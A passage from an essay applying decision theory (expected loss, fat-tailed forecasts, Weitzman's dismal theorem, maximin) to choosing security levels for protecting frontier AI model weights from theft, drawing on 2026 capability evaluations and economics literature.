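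That is a decent result for a straight-line extrapolation, but it is only one check on one index. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence, found only seven systems with public records of both the resources used and the resulting capability. Developers have private records of their own runs and can probably forecast better than outsiders, but outsiders cannot tell how much better.

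### Surprises in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so the revision roughly doubled the one-year forecast. Newer models then exceeded the revised projection too.

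Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The trend began only in early 2025, so the baseline for these comparisons is short. Epoch AI also found it unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because the companies using it had also started spending far more on the search.

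The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months. A developer relying on that timeline would decide to activate SL5 six months before the trend predicted a dangerous model. If the model arrived seven months early, it would arrive a month before the developer had planned to make that decision.

Evidence of a dangerous capability can arrive after a model's weights already exist. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that tests over the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's risk framework, for models that could attack well-defended targets without human help, and its previous models had reached only the level below. OpenAI strengthened protection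 and encryption for the weights, among other controls, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Some work with the weights had already been done under weaker controls. The statement contains no earlier forecast, so it shows a late discovery but not necessarily a failed prediction.

A failed prediction came to light on 1 December, when AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network without planting any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".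 A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A pass-or-fail test can also make steady progress look sudden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, used challenges with several grades of difficulty and found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but not a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top grade.

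AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the results are a better guide to what a thief could do than to what a member of the public could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, but a thief with the weights can remove the training behind those refusals.

### Surprises after training

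What a model can do depends partly on how people use it after training. They can give it better software tools and instructions, or let it use more computing power on each task (inference compute). Researchers call the effort to get the most out of a model elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues gave it a deliberately simple set of tools, and 62.2% with the best public set-up. That 29-point difference is larger than any forecast error in the table, and it required no further training.

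The surprise with Mythos Preview, by contrast, came from training, which changed the weights themselves. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. A developer that tested only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the finished model, however good its tools were.

The distinction matters for security because the two kinds of surprise come at different times. A developer that tests a model thoroughly at the end of training can find any surprise from training and raise the security level, at least for the finished weights. Better tools may come a year later, and they will also work on a copy stolen in the meantime. The developer therefore needs to forecast the most that a thief could get out of the weights while the copy is still useful, which will usually be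 more than the model's score at release shows.

Standard tests don't aim to measure that maximum. To compare models fairly, AISI caps the amount of text a model may process in its task-length measurements and uses simple tools. It acknowledges that this "understates what models can do" (quoted in Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*). The extra computing power isn't necessarily expensive, either. Constantin reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

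### From scores to harm

Even a perfect forecast of test scores would leave the developer unsure which outcome in the loss table to expect, because the outcomes describe harm, which depends on things that tests do not measure. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have clear goals and quick feedback, and Epoch AI cautions that a high score on them does not mean that AI can automate real AI research, the capability that defines outcome D. The AI Digest survey also suggests that consequences are harder to forecast than scores. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue, like harm, depends on what people do with the models.

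Outcome A is defined by comparison with models that anyone can download, so the developer must forecast their capability too. The security company Flare estimates that open models are 6 to 18 months behind the best models. A theft would do much less damage if the gap were 6 months than if it were 18, even if the stolen model's scores were the same in both cases.

Forecast errors can also be much larger for harm than for scores. A score can't go above 100%, so a forecast of 62% can be at most 38 points too low, but harm has no such limit. In the example, moving from C to D multiplies the damage by ten, yet the two models' scores may be within a few points of each other on every test.

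### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail if its extreme outcomes become improbable only slowly. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that the damage X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for any x above a minimum m.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. Damage ten times as large is a tenth as likely when α is 1 and a thousandth as likely when α is 3. The average damage is αm / (α − 1) when α is greater than 1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because extreme outcomes grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. The tail can therefore determine which security level the expected-loss rule selects.

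Harm can have a fat tail even if forecasters rarely make large errors about capability. Suppose that the chance of a model being at least t months ahead of the trend halves with every three months added to t, and that the damage from a theft doubles with every three months of progress. Each doubling of the damage then halves the probability, which is a Pareto distribution with an index of 1. If the damage takes six months to double, the index is 2, and if it takes six weeks, the index is 0.5. In general,

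α = time for the damage to double ÷ time for the probability to halve.

The three-month figures are invented, but the formula shows what the developer would need to know. The developer could estimate the second time from records of past forecasts. Nobody has measured the first, and there was little data for doing so because no theft of weights had been confirmed as of December 2025.

Suppose the developer had a few relevant observations, such as one damage figure for each of five model generations. The usual estimate of α from n observations above m is n divided by the sum of ln(x / m), and its standard error is roughly α / √n. If five observations give an estimate of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 3.1. Damage ten times as large is about a third as likely at the lower end of that interval, where the average damage is infinite, and less than a thousandth as likely at the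 upper end. A hundred observations would narrow the interval to between 1.2 and 1.8, but a developer that releases one generation a year would need 100 years to collect them.

This calculation assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but real data would be worse. The observations would not be independent, because each generation of models builds on the last, and a new training method can change the distribution altogether. The worst outcomes would probably also be missing from the data, because the developer has to choose a security level before one occurs.

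### The European duty to forecast

The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to make a forecast of this kind. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Code, a developer divides major risks into tiers and describes the safety and security measures each tier would need. For each risk, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, allows the estimate to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and lets developers draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. Developers must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

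A developer that gives a full distribution over dates can use it to choose a default level. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of exceeding the current tier by the time its next run finishes, it can use that probability to plan the run's security. But the duty covers only the first step beyond the current tier. If the tiers matched the outcomes in the example, a developer whose best model was in B would have to forecast when it would go beyond B, but not how likely it was to reach D. The Code deals with inference compute elsewhere, in one of its recitals (the statements of principle before the commitments), which says developers should consider the computing resources available when a model is in use.

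### The forecasts in the example

The imaginary developer's baseline forecast gives outcomes A to D probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. Because the evidence doesn't establish how likely D is, the example also allows D any probability from 0.2% to 10%. A, B and C stay in the same proportions to one another, so if D has probability p, each of their baseline probabilities is multiplied by (1 − p) / 0.99.

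| Forecast | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest D | 60.5% | 30.2% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Baseline | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Highest D | 54.5% | 27.3% | 8.2% | 10% |

These numbers are assumptions, like those in the loss table, and don't follow from any of the studies of forecast accuracy. They correspond to tails of different fatness. In the baseline, the chance of damage of at least 100 is 10% and the chance of damage of at least 1,000 is 1%, as in a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 over that range. The same calculation gives an index of about 1.7 for the lowest probability of D and about 0.3 for the highest. Damage in the example is capped at 1,000, so its average is always finite.

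The expected-loss rule needs a single forecast, which is the baseline, while the ambiguity-averse rules use the whole range. Keeping A, B and C in proportion simplifies the arithmetic, but it assumes that the only uncertainty is about D. The Cybench results and OpenAI's risk ratings suggest that a real developer should also be unsure about the split between B and C.

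## The expected-loss rule and fat-tailed forecasts

With the baseline forecast of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% for outcomes A to D, the expected-loss rule compares these probability-weighted losses:

| Level | From A | From B | From C | From D | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| SL3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.88 | 3.02 | 9.5 |
| SL4 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| SL5 | 36 | 18.12 | 5.58 | 0.8 | 60.5 |

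The developer chooses SL3 because it has the lowest expected loss, even though it is the best level only in outcome B and the developer is 70% sure that another level will turn out to be better. In the other likely outcomes, SL3's loss is close to the best level's. It is 2 higher in outcome A and 12 higher in outcome C. In outcome D it is 222 higher, but a 1% chance of that adds only 2.2 to the expected loss.

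The probability of theft in the example depends on the security level but not on the outcome, so there is a quicker way to get the same answer:

expected loss = security cost + probability of theft × average damage.

The average damage is 0.3 × 20 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 25. The thresholds from the loss table apply to this average, so SL3 is worth its cost above 10, SL4 above 40 and SL5 above 625. Outcome D accounts for 10 of the 25 even though its probability is 1%.

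### Why minimise an average?

An insurer can defend using averages because it sells thousands of policies, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out. But a developer trains a given model only once, and after a bad enough theft it might not get another chance. In 1954 Leonard Savage, who also proposed minimax regret, gave a defence of using averages that doesn't rely on repetition.

Savage started from axioms about how a reasonable person chooses. The person can rank any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle. The stakes don't affect which of two outcomes the person considers more likely. The most important axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some outcome, the size of that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, if SL3 and SL4 had the same loss in outcome D, the developer should ignore D when choosing between them, whether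 the loss was 100 or 100,000.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms, and a few more technical ones, chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each outcome and a numerical loss to each result, then minimised the expected loss. A developer that wants to reject the rule therefore has to say which axiom it rejects. The usual candidate is the sure-thing principle, which many people violate when they prefer betting on an urn with a known mix of balls to betting on one with an unknown mix.

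The theorem is about consistency, so it doesn't ensure that the probabilities are accurate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) points out that an action can be optimal under someone's beliefs and still be a poor one, because this kind of optimality doesn't depend on whether the beliefs match reality. A developer that was certain outcome D would never happen could minimise its expected loss perfectly even if that certainty was mistaken.

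### Where the choice changes

If outcome D has probability p, and A, B and C stay in proportion to one another, then

average damage = 15.15 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p.

The average reaches 40 when p is about 2.5%, at which point SL4 replaces SL3 as the best choice. It reaches 625 when p is about 62%, so the developer would choose SL5 only if it thought D more likely than not. SL2 is never the best choice, because A, B and C alone bring the average above 10.

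These switching points fall if stronger thieves target the weights in outcome D. If the probability of theft in D is 0.9 at SL3, 0.5 at SL4 and 0.1 at SL5, SL4 becomes the best choice when D's probability passes about 1.3%, and SL5 when it passes about 12%. SL3 still has the lowest expected loss under the baseline forecast, but only narrowly, at 15.5 compared with 16.5 for the next-best level.

In the original table, the choice between SL3 and SL4 depends on whether the probability of D is above or below 2.5%. The evidence on forecasting can't establish which, and the example allows probabilities from 0.2% to 10%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, warns against what he calls incredible certitude, meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can properly defend. Recommending SL3 because D has a probability of 1% would be an example.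 The arithmetic is correct, but a developer that presented the result without the 2.5% threshold would hide how easily the recommendation could change.

### Gordon and Loeb's limit on spending

The best-known economic model of security spending applies the expected-loss rule to a budget instead of a list of levels. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm protecting one set of information. Without extra spending, its expected loss is vL, where v is the probability that an attack succeeds and L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. Spending z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to minimise

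S(z, v) × L + z,

so it should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected damage by exactly one dollar.

For two broad classes of the function S, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. In the simple case S = v × e^(−kz), each extra dollar removes about the same fraction k of the remaining risk, and the best budget is ln(kvL) / k, if that is positive. Dividing by vL gives ln(x) / x, where x = kvL, which reaches its maximum of 1/e at x = e. The best budget is usually well below this limit, because a little money removes most of the risk when security is very effective, and hardly any security is worth buying when it is very ineffective.

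In the example, the expected loss at SL2 is 12.5, so the 37% limit is 4.6. SL3 costs 2, which is within the limit, and SL4 costs 10, which exceeds it. This is consistent with choosing SL3. But if D's probability is between about 2.5% and 4%, the expected-loss rule selects SL4 even though its cost exceeds the limit. This can happen because Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts with smoothly diminishing returns, while this developer can only choose between four packages. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the limit to many more functions, while Willemson and Hausken showed that it can fail for functions that don't meet Lelarge's conditions.

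Other assumptions fit model weights badly. Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of an attack as fixed, although thieves will try harder to steal a better AI model. They also assume that a firm can bring the probability of a breach arbitrarily close to zero by spending enough, which some of RAND's experts would deny when the attacker is one of the most determined states. They say that their model isn't intended for catastrophic losses or national assets, because nobody facing a catastrophe would care only about the average loss. A developer could reasonably use the 37% limit to check its spending against ordinary criminals, but Gordon and Loeb exclude cases like outcome D.

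Gordon and Loeb's model helps to explain the "security doomer" position. They find that a firm may do best to protect moderately vulnerable information and spend little on information that is almost impossible to protect.

### The quantile rule

The effect of a fat tail is easier to see if the developer can choose any point on a continuous scale of security. Suppose that the finished model will turn out to need some level R, which the developer doesn't yet know. Each unit by which the chosen level s falls short of R costs u, and each unit by which it exceeds R costs o. Raising s slightly saves u if R is higher than s and wastes o if it isn't. The expected loss is smallest where the two effects balance:

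u × P(R > s) = o × P(R ≤ s), and therefore P(R ≤ s) = u / (u + o).

The developer should choose the security level that has a probability of u / (u + o) of being enough, where u is the loss per unit of under-securing and o is the loss per unit of over-securing. If u is nine times o, that is the 90th percentile of the required level. Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how many newspapers to stock when they can't return unsold copies.

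The formula can also be used to infer a loss ratio from the confidence level a developer chooses. A developer that insists on being 95% confident in its security is acting as if a shortfall were 19 times as bad as an equal excess, and a standard of 99% implies a ratio of 99 to 1. Manski makes a related criticism of medical trials, in which researchers customarily accept a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the existing treatment without asking how much harm that mistake would do. He thinks the acceptable chance of a mistake should fall as the harm it would do rises.

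A fat-tailed forecast doesn't always call for more security. The table compares a normal distribution with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much fatter tails. Both have the same mean and variance. Each entry shows how many standard deviations above the mean the developer should set the security level.

| Cost of under-securing to over-securing | Percentile | Normal | Student t |
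|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| 19 to 1 | 95th | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | 2.33 | 2.62 |
| 999 to 1 | 99.9th | 3.09 | 5.90 |

When under-securing is 9 times as bad as over-securing, the fat-tailed forecast leads to less security than a thinner-tailed forecast with the same variance. A few extreme values account for so much of the variance that the rest of the distribution has to be narrower. The fat tail raises the chosen security level only above about the 98th percentile, which the rule reaches only when under-securing is at least 55 times as bad as over-securing.

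This result depends on holding the variance equal. If the developer replaces the normal distribution with the t distribution without rescaling, the 90th percentile rises from 1.28 to 1.64. So a developer that learns its forecasts have fat tails should choose more security, even at 9 to 1, if the forecasts are also less accurate overall than it thought.

### Damage that grows in the tail

The quantile rule treats a shortfall of two units as twice as bad as a shortfall of one. Damage from theft may grow much faster, and in the example it is ten times as large in D as in C. This growth matters more for the choice than the shape of the forecast. With D's probability fixed at 1%, the average damage is 15 plus a hundredth of the damage in D. The choice moves to SL4 when the damage in D passes 2,500 and to SL5 when it passes 61,000, or $2.5 trillion and $61 trillion if one unit is a billion dollars.

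The table also stops at D, although worse outcomes are possible. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, suggests a way to check whether leaving them out matters. Suppose officials calculate how far buildings should be from a fault line by planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the tail may be important, but a best policy exists. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance.

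We can run the same check here by adding an outcome with ten times the damage of D, then another with ten times the damage of that one, and so on. We take the probability of each new outcome from A, where a theft does no damage. Each entry below shows the average damage and the level that the expected-loss rule selects.

| Largest damage included | Each new outcome a hundredth as likely (tail index 2) | A tenth as likely (tail index 1) | About a third as likely (tail index 0.5) |
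|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25, SL3 | 25, SL3 | 25, SL3 |
| 10,000 | 26, SL3 | 35, SL3 | 57, SL4 |
| 100,000 | 26, SL3 | 45, SL4 | 157, SL4 |
| 1 million | 26, SL3 | 55, SL4 | 473, SL4 |
| 10 million | 26, SL3 | 65, SL4 | 1,473, SL5 |

With an index of 2, the average soon settles and the developer can safely ignore the additional outcomes. With an index of 1, the average grows without limit, but so slowly that the developer would have to include damage above 10⁶³ before choosing SL5. An infinite average can therefore make little difference to a real choice. With an index of 0.5, the developer chooses SL5 after adding only four outcomes. A developer who estimates the index from a handful of observations could easily be unable to rule out any of the three columns.

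### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that using a thin-tailed forecast often won't avoid this problem, because uncertainty about the forecast itself makes the tail fat. He was writing about the climate, but he lists "runaway computer systems" among the handful of other disasters whose worst cases may be comparable.

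The same argument applies to stolen weights. Suppose that the damage from a theft doubles for every three months a model is ahead of the trend, and that forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four months. The damage grows exponentially, but the probabilities in a normal tail shrink even faster, so the average damage is finite, at about 1.5 times the damage from a model exactly on trend.

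Now suppose the developer doesn't know the standard deviation and has to estimate it from past forecasts. It can't rule out a much larger one. When it averages over the possible values, the normal distribution becomes a Student t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the error. Damage grows exponentially with the error, which eventually outpaces any power, so the average damage is infinite. More data make the tail shrink faster, but the average stays infinite however many observations there are.

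In Weitzman's own version, the exponential growth comes from people's aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to a society that has less, and Weitzman uses the common formula for that worth, C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, a society that has lost 90% of its consumption values an extra unit 100 times as highly as before. Weitzman calculates how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future, and the amount is infinite if the scale of future shocks is uncertain in the way just described.

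To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. Under his dismal theorem, the value of the guaranteed unit of consumption rises without limit as this willingness to pay rises, for any fixed amount of data. In his numerical example, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is valued at 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. If it is valued at 100 times, roughly the usual figure for an individual life, they should be willing to give up 33%.

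The proof assumes that, before seeing any data, the forecaster assigns probabilities to very large values of the unknown scale that fall no faster than a power of that scale. Weitzman defends this as the natural choice for someone with no reason to favour one scale over another. A developer with good reasons to rule out enormous forecast errors could start from a different assumption and get a finite average, but the result would then depend on exactly how it ruled them out.

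If the average loss from theft is infinite, the expected-loss rule can't rank the security levels in the example, because every level leaves some chance of theft and so has an infinite expected loss. The developer could instead average the difference in loss between two levels. SL5 would then beat SL4 by an infinite amount, and so would any other measure that made theft slightly less likely in the worst outcomes, whatever it cost. Weitzman takes the infinity as a warning that the answer depends heavily on the part of the forecast that forecasters know least about, not as a reason to spend everything on prevention.

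The example shows a small version of this effect. If the developer gives equal weight to forecasts of 0.2%, 1% and 10% for outcome D, its average forecast is 3.7%, and the rule selects SL4. Either of the two lower forecasts alone would lead to SL3, but the 10% forecast accounts for most of the average.

### Bounded losses and thin evidence

Nordhaus first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), arguing that the theorem needs special conditions, such as harm with no upper limit, that many real situations do not meet. In his 2010 paper, he imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original formula, people should pay even if the chance of an impact were one in 10²⁰ or far smaller. No society behaves like that, and it is hard to believe that one should.

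Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For the larger declines, the tail index was about 4.2. Using a more cautious value of 3, he calculates that the infinity would appear only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. But for declines of more than 70%, the index was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and several of the most extreme observations came from Liberia. The ten-year periods also overlap, so the real uncertainty is larger. The record covers wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, which may be a poor guide to the damage from a type of theft with no confirmed case.

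Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, shows that once harm has a limit, a thin-tailed forecast can justify more protection than a fat-tailed one. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of future warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% under the exponential and 4.1% under the Pareto. Pindyck measures how much prevention is worth by the average value of an extra unit of consumption, which grows with warming. With no limit, this average is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. If the value stops growing at 5°C, his formulas give 10.4 under the exponential and 7.9 under the Pareto, because the exponential makes moderate warming more likely. If it stops growing at 15°C, they give 13 and 17, so the fat tail again justifies more protection.

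In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepts that a limit removes the infinity, but he says the answer then depends on the limit, which nobody knows how to set. Pindyck's own numbers support him, since moving the limit from 5°C to 15°C reverses the comparison. The two sides are closer than they seem. Weitzman shows that a calculation can't be trusted to justify modest spending if it leaves out the tail, which is consistent with Nordhaus and Pindyck's finding that a fat tail doesn't automatically justify extreme spending.

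Nordhaus also points out, more importantly for security, that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future could be but includes no policy for changing it. If the worst asteroids would hit whatever people did, their damage would be the same under every policy and wouldn't affect the choice. Likewise, if the most capable states succeeded as often against SL5 as against SL4, the damage in outcome D wouldn't affect the choice between the two levels, whether it was 1,000 or 10 million. The tail matters to the choice only if stronger security makes such thefts less likely.

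Nordhaus also suggests waiting to see how bad things are and correcting course if necessary. Weitzman answers that this works only when people can undo the harm quickly, and he estimates that about a fifth of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after 1,000 years. Waiting to strengthen the security of model weights likewise works only until someone copies them.

### What a cap on damage does here

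Anyone who defends the expected-loss rule with Savage's axioms has to accept a limit on how bad a result can be. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that the full set of axioms can hold only if there is such a limit. But the axioms don't determine what the limit is, so the developer still has to choose a number.

The example caps damage at 1,000 units, or a trillion dollars if a unit is a billion. Suppose instead that the worst theft could kill everyone. Weitzman values an individual life at roughly 100 times a year's consumption, so the damage would be 100 years of world consumption, or 10 million units at about $100 trillion a year. If outcome D does that much damage, the developer should choose SL4 once D's probability passes about 2.5 in a million, and SL5 once it passes about 61 in a million. Weitzman thinks this value may be much too low for such a catastrophe, and a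 higher one would lower both thresholds.

A developer that reasons this way about theft should do the same for its other dangers, and it may not be able to afford all the precautions this would justify. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of national income if it were the only one. Together they would require 120%, so society has to spend less than 10% on each. A developer also has to pay to prevent misuse by its customers and to test whether its models are safe, and money it spends on SL5 is not available for either.

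## Maximin: protecting against the worst outcome

The expected-loss rule depends on the probability of outcome D, which is the number the developer knows least about. Maximin does not use that probability and selects the level with the smallest worst-case loss. In the original table, the largest losses are 500 for SL2, 302 for SL3, 110 for SL4 and 80 for SL5, so the developer chooses SL5. If nobody can build SL5 yet, the developer chooses SL4, or SL3 if it can't reach SL4 either.

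All four of those losses are in outcome D, so the other three columns don't affect the choice. Under the baseline forecast, the model has a 99% chance of turning out to be A, B or C, and in each of these SL5's loss is at least 42 higher than the best level's. On average, SL5's loss is 51 higher than SL3's.

### Wald's rule

Abraham Wald developed the rule for problems such as factory inspection. An inspector tests a sample of goods and must accept or reject the whole lot without knowing what share of it is defective. If the inspector knew how often good and bad lots arrive, the best procedure would be the one with the lowest average loss. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, points out that in many problems no such probabilities exist, or nobody knows them. In those cases he thought it generally reasonable to choose the procedure d with the smallest value of

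max r(F, d), taken over every possible F,

where F is the unknown truth, such as the share of defective goods, and r(F, d) is the average loss from procedure d if F is true. Wald called this a minimax solution because he worked with losses rather than gains. The entries in the loss table are averages of the same kind, taken over theft and no theft.

Wald also proved that, under general conditions, a minimax choice is what the expected-loss rule would select under the "least favorable" forecast. This forecast makes the lowest achievable expected loss as high as possible. In the example, it gives outcome D a probability of 100%. The expected-loss rule selects SL5 only when D's probability is above about 62%, so a developer that follows maximin acts as if it thought its model would probably automate AI research.

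### If the strongest thief always succeeds

Suppose that in outcome D, states want the model so badly that no security level stops them. The losses in D become 1,000 for SL2, 1,002 for SL3, 1,010 for SL4 and 1,060 for SL5. Maximin now selects SL2 because it is the cheapest. The developer gives up protection that would work in other outcomes, such as SL4 in outcome C, where the loss would be 20 instead of 50. The expected-loss rule includes those outcomes, and under the baseline forecast it still selects SL3, with an expected loss of 16.5 compared with 17.5 for SL2.

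The switch from SL5 to SL2 is abrupt. If SL2, SL3 and SL4 always fail in outcome D and thieves beat SL5 with probability q, the expected loss for SL5 is 60 + 1,000q, which is below SL2's loss of 1,000 when q is below 94%. Maximin therefore picks SL5 if q is 93% and SL2 if q is 95%. Since RAND's experts disagreed about the highest levels, the developer can't be sure whether q is above or below 94%.

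The same reversal happens if security works as well as in the original table but the developer lists theft and no theft as separate outcomes. The worst event at every level is then a successful theft in outcome D, with a loss of 1,000 plus the cost of the security. These are the same four losses as before, so SL2 is again the maximin choice. When maximin is applied to single events, it favors more security only if that security makes the worst theft impossible.

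The original table avoids this by averaging over whether theft occurs, much as Wald averaged over which sample was drawn. But an inspector can calculate the odds of drawing a misleading sample from a lot with a given share of defects, while the developer's odds of theft are guesses. A developer that rejects its capability forecast as too uncertain but relies on its theft odds has to explain why those odds deserve more trust.

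### Thieves respond to security, but capability does not

Wald described a statistical decision as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The experimenter chooses a procedure, and Nature chooses the truth. Worst-case reasoning makes good sense against a real opponent. John von Neumann proved that if each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random, neither can gain by learning the other's strategy when both play minimax strategies. This matters for security because an intelligence agency may well find out how a developer protects its weights.

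Wald acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, writing that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the loss. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, because the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice. This is a weak reason, since not knowing something doesn't make it hostile. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives a better way to tell a game of strategy from other choices. Outside such a game, the circumstances don't depend on what the chooser decides or on whether the chooser announces the decision in advance. If a developer publishes its security plan, thieves can search the plan for gaps, but publishing it won't change how capable the model turns out to be.

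So worst-case reasoning suits the thief's choice of attack. By RAND's scores, a criminal syndicate has a 20–40% chance of success if it uses a large stock of unknown software flaws and a chance above 80% if it tricks staff instead. Averaging the two would make the developer look safer than it is. Similarly, suppose the developer can spend its SL4 budget in two ways. Plan X leaves hackers a 2% chance of stealing the weights and corrupt insiders a 15% chance, while Plan Y leaves each a 10% chance. X has the lower average, 8.5%, but Y is safer because a thief who knows the developer has chosen X will recruit an insider.

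The developer can combine this with probabilities for capability by choosing the level s that minimises

security cost of s + Σ P(k) × damage in k × max q(s, a, k),

where the sum runs over the capability outcomes k, and the maximum is over the attacks a that a thief might try, each with success probability q. With the baseline forecast, average damage is 25, so Plan X has an expected loss of 10 + 0.15 × 25 = 13.75 and Plan Y has 12.5.

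The earlier calculation, which assumed stronger thieves in outcome D, fits this combined rule and led to SL3 under the baseline forecast. The same numbers lead to SL5 under plain maximin, regardless of D's probability.

Even a thief differs somewhat from the opponent assumed in zero-sum game theory. A state that steals a model wants to use it, not to do as much damage as possible, so the worst-case assumption should cover how the thief gets in but not what it does afterwards. This will still exaggerate the danger somewhat, because the thief won't know every weakness in the developer's defences, but probably not by much if the thief is an agency that can prepare for years.

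### Rawls's conditions

Rawls used maximin in an argument about justice, in which people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing their place in it. He thought the rule plausible when the chooser has good reason to distrust any probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. The case for it is clearest when all three conditions hold. He didn't recommend it for uncertain choices in general.

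A developer could hardly accept the theft of a model that can automate AI research. It also has some reason to distrust its probabilities, since even good forecasts of test scores are little help in predicting harm. But it probably does care what it gives up by choosing SL5. The loss under SL5 is 58 higher than under SL3 in outcome A, about 52 higher in B and 30 higher in C, and part of that is research time. SL5 also doesn't fully guarantee the minimum, because it leaves a 2% chance of theft. SL4 fits Rawls's conditions better, at least when compared with SL3. A developer choosing SL4 gives up only 8 more and reduces the loss in D from 302 to 110.

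### Harsanyi's objection and Sunstein's reply

The economist Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, you live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, which you would have to fly to. Under maximin, you would take the dull job because the plane might crash, however safe flying is. Similarly, a developer following maximin would pay for SL5 even if it thought the chance of outcome D was one in a billion.

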